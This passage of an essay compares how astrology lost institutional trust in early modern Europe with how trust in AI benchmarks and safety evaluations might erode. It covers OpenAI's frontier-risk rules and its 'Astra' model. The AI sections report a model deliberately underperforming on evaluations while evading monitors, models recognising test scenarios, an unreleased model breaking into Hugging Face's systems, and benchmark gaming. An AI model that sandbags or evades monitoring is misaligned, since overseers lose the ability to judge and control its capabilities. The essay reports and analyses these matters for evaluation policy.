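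The finding also doesn't explain why a model that predicts a Wikipedia article well should also answer medical questions correctly. A full theory would have to predict, from how a model was trained, that it will succeed at one task and fail at another. Evaluators could then use a benchmark to test the theory instead of relying on the score alone as evidence of what the model can do.

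## How universities, churches and governments let astrology go

Institutions began to drop astrology when it had no full rival, and benchmarks have no full rival yet either. Universities, churches and governments withdrew support at different times and for different reasons, and few announced a decision. In many universities, lecturers stopped teaching astrology long before anyone changed the rules.

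### Lecturers who left it out

Leiden's university opened in 1575. Pfeffer recounts that its first professors of astronomy hoped to restore astrology to the glory they thought it had in antiquity, but that their successors wanted to recover only the ancients' astronomy. The successors left astrology out of their publications without refuting it, and Vermij found the same of Dutch astronomers in general.

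Professors elsewhere could do much the same, because they had considerable freedom over what they taught. In Valencia and in Scotland, seventeenth-century astronomers lost interest in astrology and stopped lecturing on it, regardless of the statutes. The historian David Lines found that lecturers at Bologna, who had once worked through the set books in order, came to concentrate on particular topics. He also found that by the end of the sixteenth century the professors of astronomy spent most of their teaching on astronomy, partly because they were working on practical problems such as calendar reform. Pfeffer suggests that this made the astrological chapters easier to skip, though Lines does not claim this.

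Students lost interest too. Astrology was part of the arts course in Spain, and Lanuza Navarro's *La astrología en las universidades castellanas durante el siglo XVII* describes manuscripts that record what Salamanca and Alcalá taught. But by the middle of the seventeenth century, it was one of several subjects at Salamanca that attracted few students, and some people there proposed to suppress it. Bored lecturers probably drove students away, and the low attendance then gave the university a reason to cut the subject.

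Universities kept formal astrological duties long after enthusiasm for astrology had faded. At Bologna, the astronomers' interest was fading by 1600. Yet according to *From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops*, the holders of the astronomy chairs there still had to produce astrological almanacs for medical students as late as 1799, and those at Salamanca as late as 1770. The paper also cites Rutkin's finding that every Italian university had someone teaching astrology, either directly or within another course such as medicine, until the end of the seventeenth century. These requirements are weak evidence that the professors, or anyone else, trusted the forecasts.

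Oxford was unusual in imposing an open ban. Its 1619 statutes for the new chair of astronomy "utterly debarred" the professor from teaching any judicial astrology.

In Scotland, university teachers made the case against astrology part of the course. *Astrology in Early Modern Scotland ca. 1560-1726*, a thesis that draws on students' notebooks, shows that all the Scottish universities had taught astrology. Most Scots accepted it until at least the last quarter of the seventeenth century, although they had long known the arguments against it. *Tractatus physicus*, the 1674 Latin version of a physics textbook by Jacques Rohault, a French follower of Descartes, included a chapter against astrology. Notebooks from Edinburgh show that the regents, who took a class through its whole course, often taught that chapter. David Gregory, a prominent Newtonian at Edinburgh, told his students that astrology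 had no place in natural philosophy and that universities should not teach it.

A student who learned physics from Rohault's textbook read the objections to astrology alongside the rest of the subject, and might never open an astrologer's manual. Teaching the objections this way was probably more effective than any single argument, because it reached each new class before the students had formed a view. But the thesis also cites astrologers' worsening reputation and the difficulty of testing astrology by experiment. These factors overlapped within a few decades, so it is hard to say how much the textbook did by itself.

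### Padua, where astrology came back

The University of Padua belonged to the Venetian Republic and mainly trained physicians. It had at least twelve chairs of medicine and one of mathematics, so astrology's place there depended largely on what the medical professors thought of it.

Many physicians and professors doubted astrology. In 1541 Padua's College of Physicians rejected an astrological explanation of an epidemic because nearby towns, presumably under the same stars, had escaped it. In the early seventeenth century Santorio Santorio, a professor of medicine best known for his measurements of the human body, used a thermometer to look for heat in moonlight and found too little to affect health. His colleague Cesare Cremonini attacked astrology in lectures on Aristotle. Both men rejected the idea that the earth moves around the sun, so they cannot have given up astrology because of Copernicus.

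Politics then reversed the trend, as Martin (2022) explains in *Medicine and the heavens in Padua's Faculty of Arts, 1570–1630*. Santorio and Cremonini belonged to the circle of Paolo Sarpi, a friar who opposed the pope's interference in Venice. The circle lost influence in the 1620s, and in 1624 the university did not renew Santorio's contract. Giovanni Corner, a leader of the pro-Roman party and one of the patricians who oversaw the university, brought Pompeo Caimo from Rome to teach anatomy.

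Caimo practised astrology and taught that living things contain a celestial heat. German students mocked him for knowing little anatomy. Cremonini published a book against his theory in 1626, but the university still hired Andrea Argoli in 1632. Argoli defended the old doctrine that the heavens govern the turning points of fevers. He published rules for predicting how long an illness would last and demonstrated them with horoscopes of famous rulers and churchmen.

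Astrological medicine returned because the men who made the appointments had changed. No one had explained why the neighbouring towns stayed healthy in 1541, or had found more heat in moonlight. The men making the appointments may not have cared much about astrology, since Martin sees no religious motive in Santorio's and Cremonini's attacks on it, and the pro-Roman party may have chosen Caimo because it trusted him, not because he cast horoscopes. An observer at Padua in 1615 could reasonably have thought astrology was finished there.

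### What the churches forbade

The Catholic Church restricted astrology without banning all of it. Following Thomas Aquinas, the officials who compiled the Index of Forbidden Books prohibited works that claimed to predict people's free choices with certainty, but permitted astrological works on navigation, farming and medicine. An astrologer who claimed only that the stars influence people's choices without determining them could therefore hope to stay within the rules. But Aquinas had elsewhere taken a stricter position on predicting free choices, and Popes Sixtus V and Urban VIII based stricter papal decrees on it in 1586 and 1631.

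Officials enforced these rules unevenly, and Pfeffer thinks the rules' main effect was indirect, in making it unwise to discuss astrology in public. Luís Ribeiro has found a stark difference between what Jesuits printed about astrology and what they wrote in manuscript. A cautious author could keep casting charts for private clients while leaving astrology out of his books. Younger readers, who saw only the books, would have had less reason to take it up. Ugo Baldini, who studied the Roman Inquisition's condemnation of astrology, concluded that scholarly habits and institutional practice changed before ideas did.

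Protestants disagreed about astrology. Philip Melanchthon, Luther's colleague, refused to travel on the Baltic because of a forecast of doom, according to *From the Halls of the Academy to the Streets and Coffee Shops*. John Calvin was hostile to astrology, and the English Puritans and Presbyterians who followed him wrote against it at length.

### Faction and public order

Governments worried more about what people might do after reading forecasts than about whether the forecasts were true. A forecast that a king would soon die could encourage his enemies even if the astrologer was guessing. Roman authorities had expelled astrologers several times for this reason, and in the sixteenth century the Italian humanist Giovanni Michele Bruto wanted rulers to punish them as agitators.

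The English Civil War, which began in 1642, made astrologers popular. They supported different sides and sometimes slanted their predictions to favour their own. William Lilly, the best known, mostly favoured Parliament, though he also tried to help Charles I escape from captivity. After the monarchy returned in 1660, their wartime fame counted against them. In 1664 the astrologer John Heydon, a lawyer with a classical education, complained that the revolutionary decades had let shoemakers, bricklayers, gunsmiths and porters write and teach astrology.

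Patrick Curry, a historian of English astrology, attributes much of its fall to these events. In The Astrology Podcast's *Prophecy and Power, with Patrick Curry and Nicholas Campion* (2024), he argues that judicial astrology flourished from the 1640s to the 1660s and then collapsed very quickly. He finds it implausible that everyone believed in it and then decided within a few years that it was false. In his view, social and political changes had made the country less welcoming to astrologers. This is a good objection to the idea that astrology was suddenly refuted. However, Oxford barred its professor from teaching judicial astrology 23 years before the war began, so the war cannot have started the retreat in the universities. Curry's account better explains why educated people outside the universities became embarrassed by astrology after 1660.

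Something similar happened in France. Jean-Baptiste Morin gained his chair of mathematics at the Collège royal in 1629 through powerful churchmen who believed in astrology and consulted him on matters of state. He wrongly forecast Pierre Gassendi's death during a quarrel between the two men that overlapped with the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653. Cambridge University Press' *The Fronde, the Court, and the Cosmos*, a summary of research by Garau, notes that they had patrons on opposite sides. Morin had aligned himself with Cardinal Mazarin, the chief minister, while Gassendi was close to Louis de Valois, the governor of Provence and a prominent opponent of Mazarin.

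Valois was devoted to astrology, so his party is very unlikely to have attacked Morin for being an astrologer. Mazarin seemed reluctant to defend Morin after returning to power, and this hurt Morin more than the attacks did. Garau infers from this reluctance that the French elite no longer wanted people to connect politics with astrology. Mazarin may also have had more urgent business than a professor's feud, and one minister's inaction is limited evidence of what the whole elite wanted.

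From the later seventeenth century, European governments increasingly issued edicts against astrology. They presented it as a superstition that threatened public order, and some, including Denmark's, banned predictions in almanacs. By then rulers gave up little by acting against astrology, because they were mostly restraining printers. Two generations earlier, a ruler might have had to dismiss a trusted adviser.

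### Silence at the Royal Society

The Royal Society, founded by a group of experimenters in London in 1660, never condemned astrology. In *The Royal Society and the decline of magic*, Hunter (2011) argues that individual Fellows held all kinds of opinions about magic, and that the Society as a body left the subject alone. He disagrees both with historians who think the Society set out to discredit magical beliefs and with those who think such beliefs were part of its character.

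The Royal Society stayed silent on magic and astrology because its Fellows disagreed so deeply about them that a discussion would probably have split the group. History Today's *The Magic is Gone*, a review of Hunter's later book on magic, stresses that only later generations interpreted the silence as criticism. The Society's prestigious journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, accepted no astrological papers, so a reader who used it to learn what counted as science would have found no astrology there.

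In 1697 John Gadbury, a leading almanac-maker, asked the Royal Society why it did not support "Experiments in Astrology". The question was fair, because John Goad had published thirty years of weather observations in 1686, and the Fellows could have tested his rules against new records.

Hunter's explanation fits the Fellows' behaviour well, but it reveals less about how much harm their silence did. His later book mostly omits astrology because he thinks its history followed a separate course from that of magic. To show that the silence mattered for astrology in particular, a historian would need letters or diaries in which readers say they gave it up, or never took it up, because the Royal Society ignored it.

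### The campaign of the Society of Astrologers

London's astrologers had their own society before the Royal Society was founded. Pfeffer's *The Society of Astrologers (c. 1647–1684)* gives the first full account of it. Lilly counted more than forty people at the 1649 meeting. Members feasted on venison and ale, compared observations of comets and eclipses, and translated Latin handbooks into English. They included Lilly, Nicholas Culpeper and Elias Ashmole, a wealthy antiquary who paid for some of their books. Royalists and parliamentarians dined together, and Lilly boasted that nobody had argued about the king, Parliament or the army.

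The Society's members wanted to revive astrology, which they thought professors refused to teach and preachers slandered. Most English attacks on astrology at the time were religious, so the Society recruited five clergymen to defend it from the pulpit and then published their sermons. The preachers taught that Adam had founded astrology, that the children of his son Seth had developed it, and that God had used it to bring the wise men to Christ. Some of the clergymen needed persuading. Robert Gell agreed to preach only after several members pressed him, and he was even less willing to have his sermon published.

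The Society also seems to have checked one sermon in advance. Lilly printed two paragraphs from it about five months before Edmund Reeve preached it. A critic remarked that either Lilly had foreseen the sermon in the stars or Reeve had shown him a copy.

The campaign relied on a history of astrology that scholars no longer accepted, since humanists had traced astrology to pagan star-worship. In 1653 the elderly clergyman Thomas Gataker published more than two hundred pages against Lilly and one of the Society's preachers, and seven London booksellers took copies. Although the harmless eclipse of 1652 had just given him an excellent example of a failed prediction, he spent most of the book disputing the claim that astrology was ancient and divine. He evidently thought his readers would care more about whether astrology was pagan than about how often it was wrong.

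Other critics made jokes about astrologers. A broadside of 1653, *Lillies Banquet*, showed an owl in a scholar's gown and ruff working on an astrological book. In a satirical pamphlet, coal merchants pay Lilly and his friends to forecast cold weather.

The Society's last known meeting was in 1684. Curry blames its members' radical politics, which were unwelcome after 1660, but the membership was too mixed for that to be the whole explanation. A simpler cause may have been that members were dying. In 1677 Ashmole told Lilly that he had summoned those of "our old Club" who were still "left alive". The universities were no longer training many people who could replace them. Pfeffer adds that the Society may have hurt astrology's standing by teaching it to anyone who could read English, because this made it easier for educated people to dismiss astrology as common.

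### Other ways to earn a living

Some of the Society's members also had other skills to sell. Vincent Wing used his almanacs to advertise himself as a surveyor and mathematics teacher, and told readers which shop sold the instruments they would need. A fall in demand for horoscopes would have inconvenienced a man like Wing but not ruined him.

By the eighteenth century, astrologers also had to compete with new experts in economic, social, medical and weather forecasting. These experts answered only some of the questions that people had brought to astrologers. A merchant might consult one about trade, but none of them could tell him whether to marry. Astrologers therefore lost clients with money and public business sooner than they lost clients who were anxious or lovesick.

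Mathematicians who kept up astrology also risked their reputations. Many people already took them for conjurors, and the growing number of astrologers without a university education made the association worse. Pfeffer compares them with early eighteenth-century chemists, who were trying to establish chemistry as a profession and separated it from alchemy to protect their own standing. In both fields, people who knew the old practice well had a professional reason to speak badly of it.

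### A professor who disowned his subject

Carlos de Sigüenza y Góngora, the professor in Mexico City who called his own almanac forecasts a waste of time, had nearly all of these motives. His predictions kept failing, and he had access to the latest European astronomy. He complained that he lost more credit with his European colleagues by compiling almanacs than he earned in reales, the local coin. The Inquisition's censors also read his drafts and crossed out words such as "uprising", which they considered "not convenient at the present times".

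Sigüenza also became cosmographer to the kingdom in 1680 and chaplain of a hospital in 1685. A prominent European had recently questioned his ability as a scholar, a delicate matter for a Creole, a person of Spanish descent born in the Americas. Sigüenza replied with printed attacks on astrology, which he dedicated to the viceroy's wife. Historians whom Pfeffer cites read these partly as a way to assert his authority and defend the science of his homeland. He used his profession as a credential, writing in 1690 that as an astrologer he knew very well "the foot on which astrology limps". One censor asked why a man who earned his living by teaching astrology would criticize it so openly.

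Failed forecasts alone can't explain when Sigüenza spoke out against astrology. He had practised it since his youth and must have been getting predictions wrong for decades. By 1690, however, he had two other posts and an audience in Europe that would think better of him for admitting that his predictions failed. The admission could still have been sincere, because he may have had good evidence against astrology for years before he had much to gain by saying so.

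### The death of John Partridge

In 1708 Jonathan Swift, the Irish clergyman and satirist, published a set of predictions under the name Isaac Bickerstaff. He forecast that John Partridge, a popular London almanac-maker, would die of a raging fever on 29 March at about eleven at night. Shortly after that date Swift published an anonymous report saying that Partridge had died about four hours earlier than Bickerstaff had predicted.

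Partridge protested in his next almanac that he was alive. Swift answered that no living man could have written such rubbish, and that a new almanac proved nothing, since several almanac-makers had continued to publish long after their deaths. Printers did go on using the names of dead astrologers on almanacs that other people wrote.

Morin had made the same kind of forecast about Gassendi in earnest, and Gassendi's side had answered with a learned pamphlet in Latin. Swift imitated an astrologer instead of arguing about the planets. He made his forecast more precise than astrologers usually risked and relied on his readers to find it funny. The joke worked because many of them had already stopped taking astrology seriously, so it is better evidence of astrology's low standing than of what caused it.

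Ridicule was not new either, as the owl of 1653 shows. Pfeffer suggests that the more important change came afterwards, when many people who rejected astrology in the eighteenth century simply ignored it. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, those who rejected it had still felt a need to show it, often through satire. Swift would have had little reason to mock Partridge if nobody had been buying Partridge's almanacs.

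### Status loss or censorship

The historian Steven Vanden Broecke has asked whether astrology became marginal to the elites of early modern Europe or whether those elites deliberately pushed it aside. He calls the first interpretation "status loss", meaning that astrology had always depended on outside support and declined when that support wore away. In the second interpretation, "censorship", powerful people set out to destroy astrology's legitimacy.

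The papal bulls, the Oxford statute and the edicts against prediction are clear cases of censorship. The behaviour of the astronomers at Leiden and Valencia fits a loss of status, since they stopped teaching or writing about astrology without being ordered to. Pfeffer concludes that both processes took place and probably cannot be completely separated. She must be right about Catholic countries, where an author who feared the censor and one who had lost interest in astrology would both have left it out of their books.

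If censorship had been the main cause of the decline, astrology should have lasted longest where censors were weakest. Lanuza-Navarro and Ávalos-Flores, in *Astrological prophecies and the Inquisition in the Iberian World*, stress that people studied and practised astrology differently where the Inquisition was active. Yet astronomers in the Dutch Republic, with relatively little censorship and no Inquisition, were among the first to abandon astrology, while Salamanca's professors still had to write astrological almanacs in 1770. The comparison is rough, because the Church permitted the medical astrology in such almanacs, but it suggests that scholars did not need censorship to give up astrology and that censorship did not always make them do so.

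Vanden Broecke dislikes the idea of status loss because it seems to assume that astrology had no connection with reality and survived only through its patrons. Pfeffer replies that all knowledge needs outside support before people will count it as knowledge. Astronomy, too, depended on princes and universities. But astrologers found lost support much harder to win back, because they had no demonstration comparable to an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, which a new patron could check.

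### What survived

Astrology itself did not disappear. Curry divides the English version into three levels and argues that they had different fates after 1660:

| Level | What it involved | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Learned theories about how the heavens affect the earth | Disappeared or died |
| Middling | Predictions from individual horoscopes | Declined |
| Popular | Traditional practices that served labouring people | Survived |

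He attributes the difference partly to the upper classes' growing distance from everyone else. As gentlemen withdrew from the culture they had shared with their tenants and servants, they came to treat astrology as vulgar. They could easily call it that because the universities no longer taught it and most of its visible practitioners had little education.

The scheme describes the results well, but social distance can't be the only reason people in the middle lost interest. Sarah Cowper, a Londoner, accepted astrology in her diaries until about 1701 and then changed her mind. Cheap books, newspapers and public libraries were carrying scholars' arguments to readers like her. William Pooley's work on witchcraft also suggests that many people had never been firm believers. If they had always been unsure about astrology, the rapid collapse that puzzles Curry would have required only a small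 change of opinion in each person.

Medical astrology remained a busy trade into the eighteenth century, although most of its practitioners had not been to university. Popular almanacs still used the heavens to explain epidemics long after learned physicians had turned to other causes. According to Casebooks' *Early modern astrology*, people have continued to practise astrology to the present day.

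The almanac trade survived too, but almanacs contained less and less astrology, partly because governments intervened. Some almanac makers were also losing faith in it. Jacob Taylor, who made almanacs in Philadelphia at the turn of the eighteenth century, wrote that his fancy for astrology had once been "burning hot" but had now "grown very cold".

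## Who relies on AI evaluations and how their trust could end

Professors, physicians and rulers gave up astrology at different times, because each group had used it for something different. AI evaluations also have several groups of users, who could lose confidence in them separately. AI companies consult test results before releasing a model, regulators ask for them, businesses use them to choose products, and investors and journalists use them to judge which company is ahead.

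### A company's own safety rules

Some AI companies have published rules that base how they handle a model on what it can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is a detailed example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

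OpenAI has set two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

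OpenAI's thresholds describe a model's effects in the world. For example, a model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline. No benchmark measures that directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as a stand-in. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold.

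OpenAI runs these tests on every covered model before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and considers how sound the tests are. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

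Under these rules, a high score leads to further inquiry, but if a model stays below all the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. The most dangerous error is therefore a score that is too low. Contamination usually raises scores, so here it mostly wastes the company's time by making a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI allows for scores that are too low by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

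Tests also affect which dangers the rules cover. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can build or adopt evaluations that measure it. OpenAI researches plausible dangers that nobody can yet measure, but it doesn't set thresholds for them.

### The decision about Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had done so well in preliminary evaluations that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded to both events by pausing some training for two weeks, putting its largest planned training run on hold, and expanding its automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to its *Pacing model development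 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, sets out the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

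The previously unknown flaws are the strongest part of this evidence, because a model can't have memorised an attack on a flaw that nobody had published. OpenAI had also questioned a success, which astrologers rarely did.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The April 2025 rules had left OpenAI to specify the safeguards for Critical models later. The company therefore wrote much of that standard while Astra's release was pending, and then judged that Astra met it. OpenAI had good evidence from tests that the model was dangerous, but it relied more on its own judgement in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient.

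OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so of its own accord, but ending an inquiry because of a low score is safe only if models don't deliberately underperform. The Preparedness Framework's answer is either to find a test that overcomes this problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored.

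Models are also getting better at recognising what a test is for. In a November 2026 study described in *Notes*, METR's page of informal research updates, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

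### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice is one way for a developer to show that it complies. The Act also lists benchmark results among the factors the European Commission may consider when deciding which models fall under these stricter duties.

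California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, leaves more to the developer. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

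None of these provisions names a benchmark or a passing score. Developers can therefore replace a faulty test without waiting for lawmakers, but they also have some freedom to choose tests that suit them.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the Act as requiring companies to benchmark all three, which is a little stricter than the Act itself. In practice, though, a company would find it hard to show an appropriate level of accuracy without measuring it.

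In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). The risks it covers include harmful manipulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed the closely related subject of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm and that the company would address it in other ways. Legal duties can evidently keep a company assessing a risk that its main safety rules no longer cover.

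Rules that require assessments can outlast belief in the assessments, as Bologna's almanac requirement outlasted its scholars' belief in astrology. A law that still requires AI evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the officials who receive them trust the results.

### Buyers, investors and the press

An inflated score can lead business buyers to pay for a model that can't do the work, which is the opposite of the risk OpenAI's safety group faces. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, which found that they routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. Those scores may still carry little weight if the company also runs its own trial.

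Buyers also see scores they cannot check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5 for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to promote a model.

Journalists use benchmark scores and spread them. Branford and Kraft cite a 2023 Forbes article reporting that GPT-4 beat 90 per cent of people taking the bar examination. Many readers will have taken this as a claim about legal work, though it only describes an examination result.

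There is less evidence about investors. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a market analyst's note, reports that Astra led in most comparisons with Anthropic's and Google's models, and makes clear that the comparisons were OpenAI's own. It also warns that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The note shows that analysts pass scores on to their clients, but not that anyone invested because of them.

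Companies that use evaluation scores to sell their models have a reason to raise those scores by any available means. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also describe how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a result on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which both organisations kept secret until o3's release, and had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The episode damaged Epoch AI's reputation for independence more than the benchmark's reputation, since OpenAI was still reporting FrontierMath scores for Astra in 2026.

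### Giving up one benchmark and giving up benchmarking

A group trusts a test for as long as a different result would change what the group does. It can withdraw that trust by ignoring a score, by demanding other evidence, or by changing a rule:

| Who | Ignoring a score | Demanding other evidence | Changing a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Leaving a test out of release documents | Asking for expert trials even after a low score | Removing automated tests from the safety framework |
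| Regulators | Filing developers' results without acting on them | Asking for independent assessments or records of incidents | Amending a law so that it no longer requires evaluations |
| Business buyers | Choosing a shortlist without a leaderboard | Insisting on a trial with their own work | Dropping scores from purchasing rules |
| Investors and the press | Covering a new model without its scores | Asking for customers' results | Banning headlines based on a company's own tests |

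Most withdrawals of trust so far have concerned particular tests. OpenAI dropped two tests from Astra's system card because recent models pass nearly every case in them. Both measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. OpenAI still tests for prompt injection with newer automated attacks, but Astra already resists 99.99 per cent of the attacks in one set, so that set may soon stop being useful too. OpenAI also recommended a replacement benchmark when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

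If AI companies and their customers gave up on benchmarking, they would stop looking for a replacement when a benchmark failed. The astrologers who blamed Stöffler for the flood forecast of 1524 kept making forecasts, whereas the later astronomers at Leiden stopped publishing on astrology. AI companies and their customers still look for new benchmarks, much as the astrologers kept forecasting, though they have better reasons to continue.

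Developers may change their rules for responding to a test result for reasons other than lost trust in the test. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The same test result would then lead to weaker safeguards than before.

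OpenAI has also begun to ask for other kinds of evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their terms cover conflicts of interest and the publication of findings.

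Benchmark results can still form part of a safety case, so these measures reduce but don't end the company's dependence on scores. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because its models were reaching thresholds it had mostly drawn up in 2023. Whether the new version still lets OpenAI end an inquiry on the basis of a low score will be a good indication of how much it trusts automated tests.

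### Why trust has survived the criticism

European Commission officials have heard the case against AI benchmarks from their own researchers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and five colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limits of benchmarking. The reviewers found doubts about what tests measure, incentives that reward the wrong things, and developers gaming the results. They also criticised testing a model once and in isolation, when people use it together with other software. They warn against placing disproportionate trust in benchmarks, and think commercial competition encourages developers to pursue record scores at the expense of wider social concerns.

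The reviewers chose publications mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't show how often scores mislead people. Similarly, a collection of failed horoscopes can't show how often horoscopes fail. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary for the public, condenses the findings into nine challenges and presents policy measures that could lessen them. The Commission has not abandoned evaluation in response, and it could hardly do so while it must enforce a law that requires evaluation.

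Branford and Kraft observe that benchmarks seem no less important now that their faults are more widely known. They attribute this partly to the culture of AI development and partly to the lack of a better alternative. The company with the top score gains publicity, downloads and citations, and a rival that stopped reporting scores might seem to be hiding something. Benchmarks also save time, since a buyer can compare thirty models on a leaderboard in a few minutes but would need weeks to try them all at work. None of these reasons depends on the scores being accurate, so a benchmark can stay popular for some time after specialists stop trusting it.

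Some people may also trust AI too readily for psychological reasons. *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared belief in AI predictions with belief in astrology. The 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. They then received invented predictions about their future as investors, attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half unfavourable. They rated each prediction from one to seven for how valid, reliable, useful and personal it seemed.

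People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. Each extra point for astrology was associated with about 0.31 of a point more for AI, after controlling for personality, attitudes and other factors. But the association was stronger for personality psychology, which is not a superstition, at 0.46 of a point. Some participants may have rated everything generously. Participants with stronger paranormal beliefs also found the AI predictions more valid, though a tendency to agree with any statement could produce the same pattern.

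Participants rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones. Those who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were not significantly more or less convinced. The experiment is a reason to be careful with personal predictions labelled as coming from AI. It provides little evidence about how much a manager would trust a leaderboard, because participants saw no record of how accurate the predictions had been.

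### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra's November 2026 proposal is aimed at that manager. In an essay accepted for publication by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he asks the field to adopt a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this norm, anyone who publishes a score would also report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests require, what they did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report the score on that part. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks.

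He supports this with earlier evidence on contamination. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' results on two widely used sets of programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 per cent.

A published verdict on each task in SWE-bench Verified would probably have been more useful than the benchmark's withdrawal, because buyers could have kept using the sound tasks.

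The proposal has practical problems. OpenAI's audit needed at least six engineers for each task it examined, which an academic group could rarely afford. If a company publishes an internal benchmark in full, other developers can train on it, although the company could instead describe how it chose the tasks and let an outside assessor inspect them. People who repeat a score may also leave out the audit trail, as they already leave out footnotes. A sales presentation does have room for two numbers, so the second score is the most practical part of the proposal.

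### The cost of too much distrust

Distrust can also go too far. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) survey 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, cover many of the same criticisms, and still call benchmarks indispensable. They conclude that scores are useful evidence if readers allow for contamination, doubtful construct validity and differences in how people run the tests. They recommend reporting separately on a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness, because a single safety score would hide weaknesses.

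In a study of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell the models apart. Such a benchmark is no longer much help in choosing between two leading models. It may still show that a small, cheap model is too weak for a job, so a company that discarded it could lose an inexpensive way to rule out bad options.

A buyer who ignores benchmarks still has to choose a model, and may rely on a sales demonstration or a colleague's enthusiasm. Suppose a flawed benchmark identifies the better of two models 75 per cent of the time, and a demonstration does so 60 per cent of the time. Over 20 purchases, the buyer would choose the better model 15 times using the benchmark and 12 times using the demonstration. The buyer should discard the benchmark only if a better method is available or if the benchmark does no better than guessing. Sigüenza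 had little to lose by giving up his almanac forecasts, because they gave him no useful information about the coming year.

A company that demands too much certainty before acting on a test can also leave people less safe. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in early August because it could not rule out the Critical level, and reached its final conclusion more than three weeks later. If it had waited for indisputable results before acting, it would have spent those weeks developing the model with weaker protection.
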